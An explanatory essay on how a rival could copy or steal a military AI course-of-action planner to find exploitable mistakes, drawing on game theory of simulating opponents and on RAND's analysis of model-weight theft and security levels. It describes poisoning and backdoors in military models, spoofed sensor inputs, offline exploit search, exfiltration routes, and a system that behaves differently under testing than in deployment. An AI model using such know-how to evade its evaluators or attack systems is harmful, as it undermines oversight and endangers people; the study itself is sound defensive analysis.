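# Copying a Rival's Military AI Planner to Find Its Weaknesses in Advance

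## What is a military AI planner, and what would a copy have to include?

A military AI planner is software that proposes, compares or selects courses of action, the armed forces' term for candidate plans that set out which units go where, in what order and against what. Staff officers have traditionally done this work by hand, over hours or days. Several armed forces are now trying out software that does parts of it in seconds, often built on the same kind of large language model that runs a commercial chatbot. Software is far easier to copy than a staff of officers, and a rival with a copy could study the planner's mistakes before any war began.

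Suppose that a country relies on such a planner to defend a strait. Its rival obtains a working copy and spends a year of peacetime testing it on a few hundred thousand invented situations, varying details such as where a convoy is and which ports are open. The copy usually recommends something sensible. But when a landing force seems to be gathering in the north and tanker aircraft are scarce, it keeps recommending that the defender commit its reserve early and in the wrong place. The rival designs a feint to exploit this mistake at the start of a war. If war comes, the feint could work if the real planner makes the same mistake and the defender's commanders follow its recommendation.

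This scenario is a projection. No documented case has turned up of one military copying another's planner and exploiting it, though a state that had done so would be unlikely to disclose it. The policy literature covers related threats. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that adversaries could corrupt a system's training data, plant hidden behaviour in the model, or feed it spoofed sensor readings during operations. They don't mention copying the planner, but spoofed readings come closest, since a military with a copy might well deliver a feint by staging what the sensors detect, and the copy would let it know in advance which false picture works.

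A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A base model is the general-purpose model on which a contractor or military laboratory builds a specialised planner. A surrogate is a model the rival uses in place of the real planner, whether an exact copy or a rough imitation. An exploit is a situation or course of action that reliably leads the planner into a damaging mistake. Offline search means looking for exploits on the surrogate without contacting the real planner, so the planner's owner sees no unusual queries.

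*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy version of this search. In 50 invented scenarios, one side (Blue) had a fixed plan, while the other (Red) drew candidate plans at random and kept the one with the highest quality score. The measure of Blue's advantage, which is 0.5 when the two plans are equally good, fell from 0.516 when Red had one candidate to 0.479 when it had sixteen. In a crude attrition model, Blue's win rate fell from 92% to 82% once Red had eight candidates. These effects are small, and the setting was synthetic, with no real planner. Red also chose its plan without regard to Blue's, so the experiment shows only that more searching makes a tougher opponent. A rival with a good surrogate would search for plans that work against Blue's planner in particular.

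### The parts of a planner

How much a rival could learn from a surrogate planner depends on how much of the original it contains, and the weights are only one component. Few real systems are open enough to study in detail. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a design study from South Korea's defence ministry, its defence research agency and Inha University, notes that secrecy makes it hard even to judge how mature existing systems are. COA-GPT, a research system from the US Army Research Laboratory, is the useful exception. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes the first version closely enough that an outsider could reconstruct much of it. That version is now old and used a modified map in the video game StarCraft II as its battlefield, but it has most of the parts a larger planner would have.

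Its base model was GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers reached through OpenAI's commercial interface, with a related model to read map images. The base model affects how the planner reads an ambiguous objective and which risks it tends to overlook. A surrogate built on a different model might produce good plans but make different mistakes, which would make it less useful to a rival looking for the original's weaknesses. A planner's base model can also change. US Indo-Pacific Command had spread AI tools throughout its headquarters when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the products of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it's working to adjust* (2026) reports that the command is now hurrying to become "model-neutral", so a rival's surrogate could go out of date for reasons that have nothing to do with the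 rival.

Many developers then fine-tune the base model on military material, which changes its weights. COA-GPT did not use fine-tuning in 2024, but Washington Technology's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) describes WarClaw, an EdgeRunner AI product that former operators and experts trained on actual military tasks. A rival who had only the untuned base would miss the effects of that training. It may have removed errors that the rival finds in the base, and it may have introduced others that the base never makes.

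Instructions and doctrine sit outside the weights, in text that the model receives before the commander's request. COA-GPT's instructions describe the model as a commander's assistant and require it to give every friendly unit one of two commands: advance to a point and fight whatever is on the way, or engage a particular enemy unit. Neither command tells a unit to hold back and wait, though ordering it to advance to where it already stands would come close. A few sentences of doctrine follow, on forms of manoeuvre and on offensive and defensive tasks. A rival running the same GPT-4 Turbo without this page of text might well get plans that keep a reserve, and would therefore be studying a different planner. Goecks and Waytowich printed the whole page in an appendix, but the owner of an operational system presumably would not publish its text.

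Other material reaches the model only when a question calls for it. At a planning event in November 2025, staff of US Space Command gathered procedural documents, doctrine, references and manuals for their AI tools to draw on in preparing the next year's campaign order, as Oxford (2026), in *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning*, reports. Some of this is public. A good deal of what planning needs is neither public nor in any central store. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, studied ammunition resupply and the scheduling of air sorties and found much of the required data only at individual units, in PowerPoint slides and home-made spreadsheets. A thief who took the weights would leave all of that behind. (CSET's complaint, though, is that the military's own tools often cannot reach the data either, and whatever the real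 planner lacks, the surrogate can do without.)

When a planner tests its options in a simulator, the simulator's assumptions affect how it ranks them. COA-GPT's simulator awarded ten points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed, and subtracted ten for each friendly loss or retreat across a bridge. Enemy ground units defended the three main crossings from fixed positions and an enemy aircraft flew a fixed patrol, so no plan was tested against an opponent who manoeuvred. This did limited harm in 2024 because the simulation ran after a human had approved the plan. But if a system picks its plan by simulated score, a copy without the simulator would rank the options differently. It also wouldn't show which enemy behaviour the simulator leaves out, which is an obvious place to look for exploits.

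Live intelligence is probably the hardest part to reproduce. COA-GPT received the type and coordinates of every unit on both sides directly from the game, but real feeds are messier. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites reporting that US Central Command's version of Maven, Palantir's software for fusing intelligence and managing targets, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A rival can invent inputs for its surrogate, but it has to guess what data the real planner will receive, including the errors. However, the rival controls much of what that data describes. Park and colleagues put a forecast of the enemy's most likely course of action near the start of the planning process, and warn that a bad forecast spoils the manoeuvre plan that follows from it. Since the rival is the enemy in that forecast, a surrogate that included this step would show the rival what the planner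 predicts it will do, and how that prediction changes as the rival moves its forces.

Even a surrogate with all of these parts could disagree with the original, because language models choose their words partly at random. Goecks and Waytowich had each variant of COA-GPT generate five plans for the same mission and simulated each plan ten times. Because StarCraft II is close to deterministic, they attributed the spread in the scores to differences among the plans. A rival who ran its surrogate once would see only one of the plans it might produce. To estimate how likely different plans are, the rival would have to run each situation many times, using the owner's settings for randomness.

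A copy of the software would also leave out the officer who reads the plan and responds to it. In the COA-GPT trials, the human input consisted of two scripted instructions. One was to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The other was to give one bridge to the scout unit alone and split the remaining ground forces between the two enemy artillery positions. The plan looked quite different afterwards, its average score rose, and the scores varied less.

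### Systems in use or on trial

The best-known American planner is Thunderforge, which the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, announced in March 2025. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* describes it as a combination of Scale AI's agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, Anduril's Lattice software and Microsoft's language models. The first customers were Indo-Pacific Command, which the Pentagon now calls US Pacific Command, and European Command. The military wanted software that would process large volumes of information, draft operations plans and orders, wargame the options automatically and show their risks side by side. According to an IEEE Spectrum report excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, several agents criticise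 a plan from the standpoint of different military domains, and the finished system is meant to query internal databases and run defence-grade simulations.

Indo-Pacific Command tried some of this in 2025 in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, told Defense One (*INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, 2025) that it was using a language model to assess courses of action, which he called a stepping stone. It is hard to tell from outside how far Thunderforge has come since. Writing for Scale AI in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) say that agents will run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight to test plans. Scale AI's sponsored page *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* claims real-world results at both commands,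 though the 36% is the company's own figure.

COA-GPT is still experimental, but its use is no longer confined to a video game. In July 2026 the Army included it in a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes it as a testbed for generating and comparing options, which leaders directed partly by drawing on a shared map. COA-GPT's programme manager said it has a "plug-and-play architecture" in which researchers can swap components without rebuilding the whole system. A copy built from the 2024 paper would therefore reproduce an older version.

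On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a newer system that is more directly involved in targeting. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* names Palantir and Lumbra as contributors and states that the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets". MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that its functions include recommending courses of action, and that it will start with decision-making and predictive targeting. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* cites a sceptic, Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who argues that some tasks require more computation than a language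 model can perform. In the same article, a defence official from outside the programme admits that governing all of the department's agents will be nearly impossible. If the department cannot keep track of its own agents, it is unclear what a complete copy would have to include.

There is much less evidence on the Chinese side. According to a report by Strider Technologies and the Special Competitive Studies Project, quoted in the 2025 Defense One article on the wargame, Chinese companies are developing AI for military decision-making and combat simulation, and some have already sold to the People's Liberation Army. This is evidence of purchases, but it does not identify a planner that Chinese commanders use, and nothing comparable to the COA-GPT paper is available to show how one would work.

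### From advice to deference

Park and colleagues divide planning into analyzing the mission, developing courses of action, analyzing those courses by wargame and simulation, and making the decision. The American systems draft and compare courses of action. Officials insist that people make the decision. In March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command wrote in a post quoted by CSET, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

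Even if that is true, the software can still have most of the influence. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, reports that in Air Force experiments in 2025, two vendors' systems produced and ranked over 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems in an hour, or around 300 per problem. No officer weighs 300 options in a few minutes, so nearly all of them are accepted or rejected on the ranking alone. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out more generally that these systems structure the choice before a human sees it. They expect people to over-trust the output, hand over more of the reasoning as the systems improve, and gradually lose the skill of doing it themselves.

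AI's role in military planning can range from advising commanders to directing them. At an Army symposium in May 2026, Major General John Cogbill said that AI is a great tool but cannot replace command responsibility, according to DVIDS's *LANPAC 2026 Panel Emphasizes the Importance of Decision Superiority* (2026). Space Command's formula, "AI generated, human curated", gives the software a slightly larger role, in which it writes the draft and the staff check it. Tadross and Jonker want the human to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", roughly from approving each step to supervising the process. At the far end, an article in Military Strategy Magazine reports speculation that commanders will become the agents of advanced AI systems, though no known force works this way.

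The position on this scale matters because a surrogate imitates software, while the rival has to fight a force. Take some invented numbers. Say that the surrogate correctly predicts the planner's top recommendation 80% of the time. If commanders adopt the top recommendation nine times in ten, whether or not the surrogate got it right, the surrogate predicts what the force will do at least 72% of the time. If they adopt it three times in ten, the guaranteed part falls to 24%, and anything above that depends on officers happening to reach the same answer by themselves. The planner and the surrogate are identical in both cases. (In practice officers may be likeliest to overrule exactly the recommendations that an exploit depends on, which would make the arithmetic worse for the rival.)

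A force doesn't stay at one point on the scale, either. Stephenson told a 2026 conference in Honolulu that his commander demands human agency in the use of offensive weapons, but that there is much more latitude when somebody is shooting at you, according to Defense One. Critics at a Washington hearing that September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An attacker can partly control how much time the defender has for checking. A commander who treats the planner as one adviser among several in an exercise may follow it quite closely on the first night of a war.

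## When does being able to predict a rival's decisions help?

Being able to predict a rival's decision perfectly sometimes doesn't help. In early 1943 the Japanese navy had to move an invasion force from Rabaul to Lae, along either the north or the south coast of New Britain. Bainbridge (2016), in *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea*, explains that the Americans knew the date and destination from radio intercepts but not the route, and had enough aircraft to guard only one. The voyage took three days. A storm would hide a fleet on the northern route for the first day, and the Americans would need a day to move their aircraft if they guarded the wrong route. They could therefore attack for two days if they guarded the north, whichever way the fleet went. If they guarded the south, they could attack for three days if the fleet went south but only one if it went north. The northern route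 was never worse for the Japanese, so the Americans had good reason to guard it even without a prediction.

The American commander moved his aircraft north without knowing the Japanese fleet's route, found the fleet there, and sank all the troop transports and half the armed escorts. He would have done the same with a perfect copy of the Japanese planning staff. The copy would have helped only if the Japanese had been about to make the mistake of sailing south, in which case he would have gained one extra day of bombing.

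Each side here had a best course of action, and neither could gain by departing from it, even after learning what the other intended. Game theorists call this pair of choices a saddle point. *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making* (Cantwell, 2003) works through a game without a saddle point, in which each side gains by learning the other's intention and hiding its own. Cantwell compares this to espionage, secrecy and deception. In such a game, a copy of the rival's planner can help, and how much it helps depends on how the planner chooses.

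### A convoy with two routes

Take a planner that must send a convoy by a northern or a southern route, while an attacker can ambush only one of them. If the attacker picks the right route, the convoy's owner loses 10 in the north, where the convoy is harder to protect, or 5 in the south. If the attacker picks the wrong route, the owner loses nothing. Whatever one side loses the other gains, which makes this a zero-sum game. (Analysts have treated real convoys this way. *A Game Theory Model of Convoy Routing* condenses a 1953 study for the US Navy in which one side divides ships and escorts among several routes and the other divides its submarines.)

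A best response is the action that does best against a given opponent's way of choosing. If the planner always goes north, the best response is to ambush the north, and the owner loses 10 every time. If it always goes south, the owner loses 5. The planner can do better with a mixed strategy, a rule that chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Let p be the probability of going north. An ambush in the north then costs the owner 10p on average, and an ambush in the south costs 5(1 − p). The attacker will pick whichever is larger, so the planner should make the larger one as small as possible, which happens when the two are equal:

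10p = 5(1 − p), so p = 1/3.

If the owner goes north one time in three, it loses an average of 10/3, or 3.33, wherever the ambush is. This is the minimax value of the game, the smallest average loss that the planner can guarantee against an attacker who knows the planner's probabilities and responds as well as possible. The attacker can guarantee inflicting the same average loss by ambushing the north one time in three, so neither side has reason to accept a worse result.

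The exploitability of a strategy is the attacker's best-response payoff minus the minimax value. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) defines it almost identically, as what a fully rational opponent can win above the value of the game. Always going north has an exploitability of 6.67, and always going south 1.67. Tossing a fair coin is no better than always going south, because the attacker can ambush the north every time and take 5 on average.

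An attacker that stole the optimal planner would learn that p is 1/3, which it could have calculated by hand. If the attacker cannot reproduce the planner's method of making its random draw, the copy gives it no advantage.

Suppose the planner keeps the same frequencies but stops drawing at random. It now goes north whenever tugs are short in the southern port and fighters are available in the north, which happens one time in three over a season. The planner's play would still look optimal to anyone who only counted convoys, but an attacker with a surrogate could enter the day's conditions and read off the route. If the surrogate is always right, the attacker takes 10 on a third of the convoys and 5 on the rest, for an average of 6.67, double the minimax value.

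Most surrogates would be wrong some of the time. If a surrogate predicts the convoy's route correctly with probability q, whichever route that is, and the attacker ambushes the predicted route, the average loss is 6.67q.

| How the planner chooses | Attacker's ambush | Average loss | Loss above 3.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always north | North | 10 | 6.67 |
| Always south | South | 5 | 1.67 |
| Secret fair coin | North | 5 | 1.67 |
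| North one time in three, secret random draw | Either route | 3.33 | 0 |
| Same frequencies, fixed by conditions, q = 0.5 | As the surrogate predicts | 3.33 | 0 |
| Same frequencies, fixed by conditions, q = 0.7 | As the surrogate predicts | 4.67 | 1.33 |
| Same frequencies, fixed by conditions, q = 1 | As the surrogate predicts | 6.67 | 3.33 |

A surrogate that is right half the time gains the attacker nothing, and one that is right 70% of the time gains two-fifths of what a perfect copy would. If the surrogate is right more than 75% of the time, the owner loses more than 5 per convoy, which is worse than if it had sent every convoy south and publicly said so.

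The condition "whichever way the convoy is going" is important. Surrogates are usually measured by their fidelity, which is how often they make the same decision as the original. In this example two convoys in three go south, so a surrogate that always predicted "south" would have a fidelity of 67%. An attacker who relied on it would always ambush the south and take 3.33, the same as without a surrogate. Fidelity helps the attacker here only if the surrogate can tell the northern convoys from the southern ones.

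Relying on a surrogate is also risky. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on adapting to opponents in poker-like games, notes that a best response to a wrong model of the opponent can itself be highly exploitable. An attacker who always ambushes the route the surrogate predicts gives up its guaranteed 3.33. If the owner has since updated the planner and q has dropped to 0.3, the attacker takes only 2. If the owner knows which version the attacker has, it can run that version itself and send each convoy the other way, and the attacker takes nothing.

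Even when a schedule is truly random, an attacker who sees part of it may be able to predict the rest. Suppose two patrols have to guard four harbours. They could toss a coin each night to choose between the first pair and the second pair, or they could pick any two harbours at random. Both schemes guard each harbour half the time. But under the coin toss, an attacker who sees a patrol in the first harbour knows which two harbours are open. Under the other scheme, the attacker knows only that one of the remaining three has a guard. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) makes the general point that two schedules can guard every target equally often but differ in how well they protect the targets once an attacker sees part of the actual draw. The owner of a planner therefore can't judge a schedule only by how often it guards each target.

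### Why real planners don't play optimally

The convoy game has four possible outcomes, and a campaign has far too many to list. *StratFormer* uses a test game with 936 information sets (situations that a player can tell apart), which is small enough to solve exactly. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) describes computing an exact best response, which is only the attacker's half of the problem, as intractable in large games. Researchers therefore settle for a lower bound, or train an attacker against the frozen strategy and measure how much it wins. A military would have the same difficulty with its own planner, because it could find out that the planner was exploitable but could hardly prove that it wasn't.

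The payoffs are a problem too. Cantwell takes the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, gives the German commander four courses of action and the Russian commander six, ranks the 24 combinations from best to worst, and uses the ranks as payoffs. This is a sensible way to get a staff to think about the enemy's options, but a rank shows only that one outcome is worse than another, and the right probabilities depend on how much worse it is. If the convoy's planner assumed a loss of 20 from an ambush in the north when the real loss would be 10, it would send the convoy north one time in five. The attacker could then ambush the south every time and inflict an average loss of 4. That would not be disastrous, but keeping the planner's random draws perfectly secret would not prevent it.

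Ordinary testing doesn't push a planner towards optimal play either. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that scoring agents against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, which exploit those opponents' particular flaws but are still exploitable themselves. The simulated enemy in the COA-GPT trials was a fixed opponent.

Military doctrine also favours predictable choices. *Military Decision and Game Theory* (Haywood, 1954) describes the American rule of the time, under which a commander picks the course of action with the greatest promise of success given what the enemy can do, rather than what the enemy probably intends. Haywood calls this rule conservative. Applied strictly to the convoy, it means going south every time, because the worst possible loss there is 5 rather than 10. This rules out the largest losses, and a rival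 can learn nothing from a surrogate that isn't already in the field manual. But the owner loses 1.67 more per convoy than with the optimal mixture. The Bismarck Sea case had a saddle point, so the same rule led to no extra loss.

Haywood thought that mixed strategies presented more difficulties but might be useful, particularly for command decisions in small organisations. One likely difficulty is that a commander who lost a convoy would have to tell an inquiry that its route had been chosen at random. Some security agencies do randomise their schedules, but military staffs choose campaign plans very differently.

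A software planner that scores its options and recommends the top one will make the same recommendation whenever its inputs are the same. The randomness in a language model's output is no substitute for a mixed strategy, because it isn't set according to the losses an ambush would cause. If a model recommended the southern route 95 times in 100, the attacker could ambush the south every time and take 4.75 on average, nearly as much as from a planner that always went south.

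### When a player can run a copy of its opponent

So far we have assumed that the planner does not change its behaviour when the attacker has a surrogate. But an owner that suspected a theft would presumably change its behaviour, and the attacker would expect it to. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) analyse this situation in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. In their version of an ordinary game, one player, the simulator, can pay a cost c to learn exactly what the other player is about to do and play the best response to it. The other player knows that this option exists but not whether the simulator has used it.

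They look for Nash equilibria, pairs of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. They prove that in every equilibrium of a zero-sum game, the simulator gets at least the value of the original game, so the simulated player does no better than it would without simulation.

In the convoy example, suppose that predicting each convoy's route reduces the attacker's payoff by 1. In equilibrium, the planner sends the convoy north only one time in ten. The attacker predicts the route half the time and otherwise ambushes the south without predicting. Predicting yields an average of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 4.5, and ambushing the south without predicting yields 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the attacker has no reason to prefer either. The planner has no reason to prefer either route, because a northern convoy loses 10 half the time and a southern one loses 5 every time, an average loss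 of 5 on both.

For any other price c below 3.33, the planner goes north with probability c/10, the attacker still pays half the time, and the owner still loses 5 per convoy. At 3.33 or more, the prediction isn't worth its price, and both sides play the original game. Kovařík and colleagues show that this pattern is typical. Between certain threshold prices, a change in the price of simulation changes the simulated player's behaviour but not the simulator's, so a lower price need not lead the simulator to simulate more often.

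Stealing a planner would cost a great deal, but each question put to it afterwards would cost almost nothing, so c would be close to zero. An owner that knew about the theft would send almost all its convoys south and lose 5 per convoy, while an owner that didn't know would keep using its one-in-three rule and lose 6.67. The thief therefore gains 1.67 per convoy by keeping the theft secret. This is a reason to use the copy sparingly, since an attacker that is always waiting on the right route will make the owner suspicious.

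These results assume that the simulator can predict even the other player's random draws. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption and let the simulator learn only the probabilities. In their rock-paper-scissors example, Alice can analyse the robot that Bob sends to play for him. If the robot picks each action with probability one-third, using a random source that Alice can't reproduce, her analysis doesn't help her. If Bob instead picks at random among three robots, one for each action, his overall probabilities are the same, but Alice can work out exactly what the robot he sent will do.

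A military therefore has to make the random draw at the moment of decision, using a source that isn't part of anything a rival could copy. Choosing one of several deterministic planners at random and fielding it for a year would not protect the owner if a thief got hold of that planner. With a secret draw for each convoy, the copy reveals only p, and the owner's loss returns to 3.33.

### When being copied helps both sides

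War may be close to zero-sum, but the months before it usually aren't, because both sides may prefer to avoid fighting. Outside zero-sum games, simulation can also benefit the player being simulated. In the 2023 paper's main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is deciding whether to let an AI system from a company called Bobble manage it. If the system cooperates, Alice and Bobble split a profit of $50,000. If it defects, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Alice expects it to defect, so she declines and neither side earns anything.

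Bobble then shares part of the source code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to test the system in a sandbox. This creates a better equilibrium, in which Alice tests five times in six and otherwise trusts Bobble without testing, while Bobble still defects 7% of the time. If Bobble never defected, Alice would stop paying for tests, and Bobble would then gain by defecting every time. Compared with Alice walking away, she gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. Kovařík and colleagues prove that a similar improvement exists whenever distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation and simulation is cheap enough.

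In a military version, two countries might both want to thin out their forces along a border. One holds back because it fears the other's planner would recommend seizing the ground it gave up. If it could run a copy of the planner and see no such recommendation, both could withdraw.

This is less promising if the planner's randomness is secret. In the 2024 paper's version of the trust game, Alice stands to earn $20,000 or lose $100,000, and she can learn only how often Bob's robot cooperates. Bob can lower that rate to about 83%, where Alice just breaks even on average if she trusts the robot. She then expects no profit to cover the cost of checking, so she stops checking, and the deal collapses as it did before. Cooperation becomes possible again if Alice can also trust Bob partially, for a smaller profit and a smaller risk. Bob then has to keep the rate at about 88% to stop her from switching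 to partial trust, and at that rate her expected profit can cover the cost of checking.

But the robot must be unable to tell partial trust from full trust. In the border case, the country withdrawing some of its forces would have to make this look like a full withdrawal, which is hard under satellite surveillance. Also, in any game where the simulated player sees the simulator's move before choosing its own, learning the probabilities cannot produce an equilibrium that is better for both sides. A planner that watches a border and then recommends a response is in that position. An owner therefore has conflicting interests, because the predictability that would let a rival trust its planner in peacetime also doubles the owner's losses in the convoy game.

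Simulation can also leave both players worse off. In another of the 2023 examples, two partners could earn 100 each from a joint business, but one of them would then put the proceeds in an account with a four-letter password. If the other partner could predict the password, they would take the money, so the first partner refuses to start the business. According to the 2024 paper, this problem disappears if simulation reveals only probabilities, because a randomly generated password is then safe.

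In some games, the simulator would be better off without the ability to predict the other player. In one, the simulator gets 2 and the other player gets 1 when simulation is impossible. If the other player expects to be simulated, it can commit to a different action, and the simulator's best reply then gives the simulator 1 and the other player 2. Deterrence works in much the same way. A country whose planner would answer any landing with an immediate counter-attack might be happy for its rival to find that out.

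It is doubtful how much of this applies to a stolen planner. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) studies AI agents that can all observe a simulation of their shared situation. It predicts that simulation will benefit everyone in most cases because each side would have to opt in, which the victim of a theft has not done. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that the gains from simulation can be proved in theory but have not yet been studied with strategic agents in the real world.

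The simulator also has to be sure that it is running the right system. Kovařík and colleagues mention that the other party could hand over fake source code, or change the code after sharing it. A thief has somewhat less reason to worry about fakes, since the owner didn't choose to hand anything over. But an owner who expected a theft could leave a doctored copy for the thief to find.

The simulated system must also be unable to tell a test from reality. People who test AI systems for safety depend on the same condition. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) models an evaluator who tests one copy of a system and then decides whether to let a second copy act in the world. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) shows that when the condition holds, and a system has some chance of misbehaving in each round of simulation, its chance of escaping notice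 shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. A rival looking for a planner's rare mistakes would benefit in the same way. If a mistake turned up in one run out of a thousand, 5,000 independent runs would miss it less than 1% of the time. But the planner would also have to make the mistake when its inputs come from real sensors and real units, and it may respond differently to a tidy invented situation even if nobody designed it to.

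## Could a rival steal the weights, and what would they reveal?

A rival that stole a planner's weights could run the model itself instead of an approximation. The difficulty of stealing them depends mostly on who is trying. For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The report lists 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, in nine categories. Four are fairly ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, undermining the access controls, and bypassing them altogether, for instance through a less secure copy. The others are attacks specific to AI systems, indirect access such as eavesdropping, physical access, compromised suppliers, and human agents. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 against real systems. The physical methods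 include armed break-in and military takeover, which matter more to an army than to most companies.

RAND also sorts attackers into five levels of capacity, and defines five security levels by which attackers a system can probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
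| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which can mount over 100 a year |
| 5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

At level 3, the owner assumes that an attacker may already be inside the organisation. Few people can use the weights, and they do so through software that makes copying difficult. At level 4, the owner no longer relies on software for critical protections. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and the chips protect the weights even while the model is running. At level 5, weights that aren't in production use are kept on a completely isolated network, with protection equivalent to that for the most tightly held Top Secret information. There are two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at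 level 5.

RAND judged in 2024 that security level 5 was not yet achievable. Its experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought level 3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

Limits on output speed help protect frontier models from theft because their weights are so large. At one megabit per second, copying two terabytes of weights out of the building would take about 185 days. But a planner's model could be much smaller, and 16 gigabytes would take only a day and a half. If a contractor fine-tuned an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and stored the changes in a separate 200-megabyte file, a thief would need to steal only that file, which would take 27 minutes. However, a planner has far fewer users than a commercial chatbot, so its owner could set a much lower limit. At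 one kilobit per second, the file would take more than 18 days, while a five-page plan would take about two minutes.

### Where the defences stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the security of AI companies' internal models, rates the leading companies' security at roughly level 3, which wouldn't stop a capable state. The estimate is hard to check from outside, but the commentary also describes worrying lapses. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began. This was access to the model, which is different from taking its weights. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

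Work on level 5 security is at an early stage. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, want to make it available to AI companies by 2028 or 2029. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their draft keeps the weights in isolated enclaves with a physical limit on outgoing data, so that the weights can't leave over the network even if the other defences fail. Data that exceeds the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Their standard is at version 0.1, and *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, is also an initial draft.

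A planner on a classified network may be better protected than a commercial model, but it is unclear by how much. Thiergart and colleagues leave the comparison between level 5 and Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's standard for cloud systems that hold secret information, to a later revision. Classified networks can also be breached, and RAND's examples of severe breaches include several US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme. If the planner uses a commercial base model, the developer presumably keeps a copy of the base weights on its own systems, where a thief could take it without breaching the military network.

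### A data centre built against states

In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed a type of data center designed to reach level 5. The proposal covers only inference, which means running an already trained model. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, so an attacker who breaks into one doesn't automatically reach the others. It uses data diodes, hardware links that can carry data in only one direction. Where information has to pass between parts with different levels of protection, the rules for the exchange are formally verified, meaning engineers have proved mathematically that they behave as specified.

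RAND believes that owners could build such centres today with proven technology. This is more optimistic than its 2024 assessment, but the new design covers a narrower task, and RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next steps. It suggests using the centres for national security and emergency response, and warns that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for many other uses.

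These restrictions would be awkward for a planner. A diode could carry intelligence reports in, but a planner that searches outside databases, as Thunderforge is meant to, has to send queries out and receive answers. Each exchange would need its own verified route, or the owner would have to copy the databases into the centre beforehand. Fixed software also conflicts with the Army's wish to swap COA-GPT's components and with Indo-Pacific Command's effort to avoid depending on one model. If the owner rarely changed the model, any copy a rival obtained would stay accurate for longer. Restricted physical access would slow repairs, which could matter a good deal in a war.

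### Has anyone done it?

No developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed that a foreign state stole a frontier model's weights, but weights have leaked. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. According to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026), American agencies have also accused Chinese companies of copying capabilities by querying US models, which doesn't require the weights.

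The known espionage cases involve secrets other than model weights. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that a court convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. In October, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, cited the incident when he called commercial and state espionage "realities", but did not say a state was responsible for the recorder.

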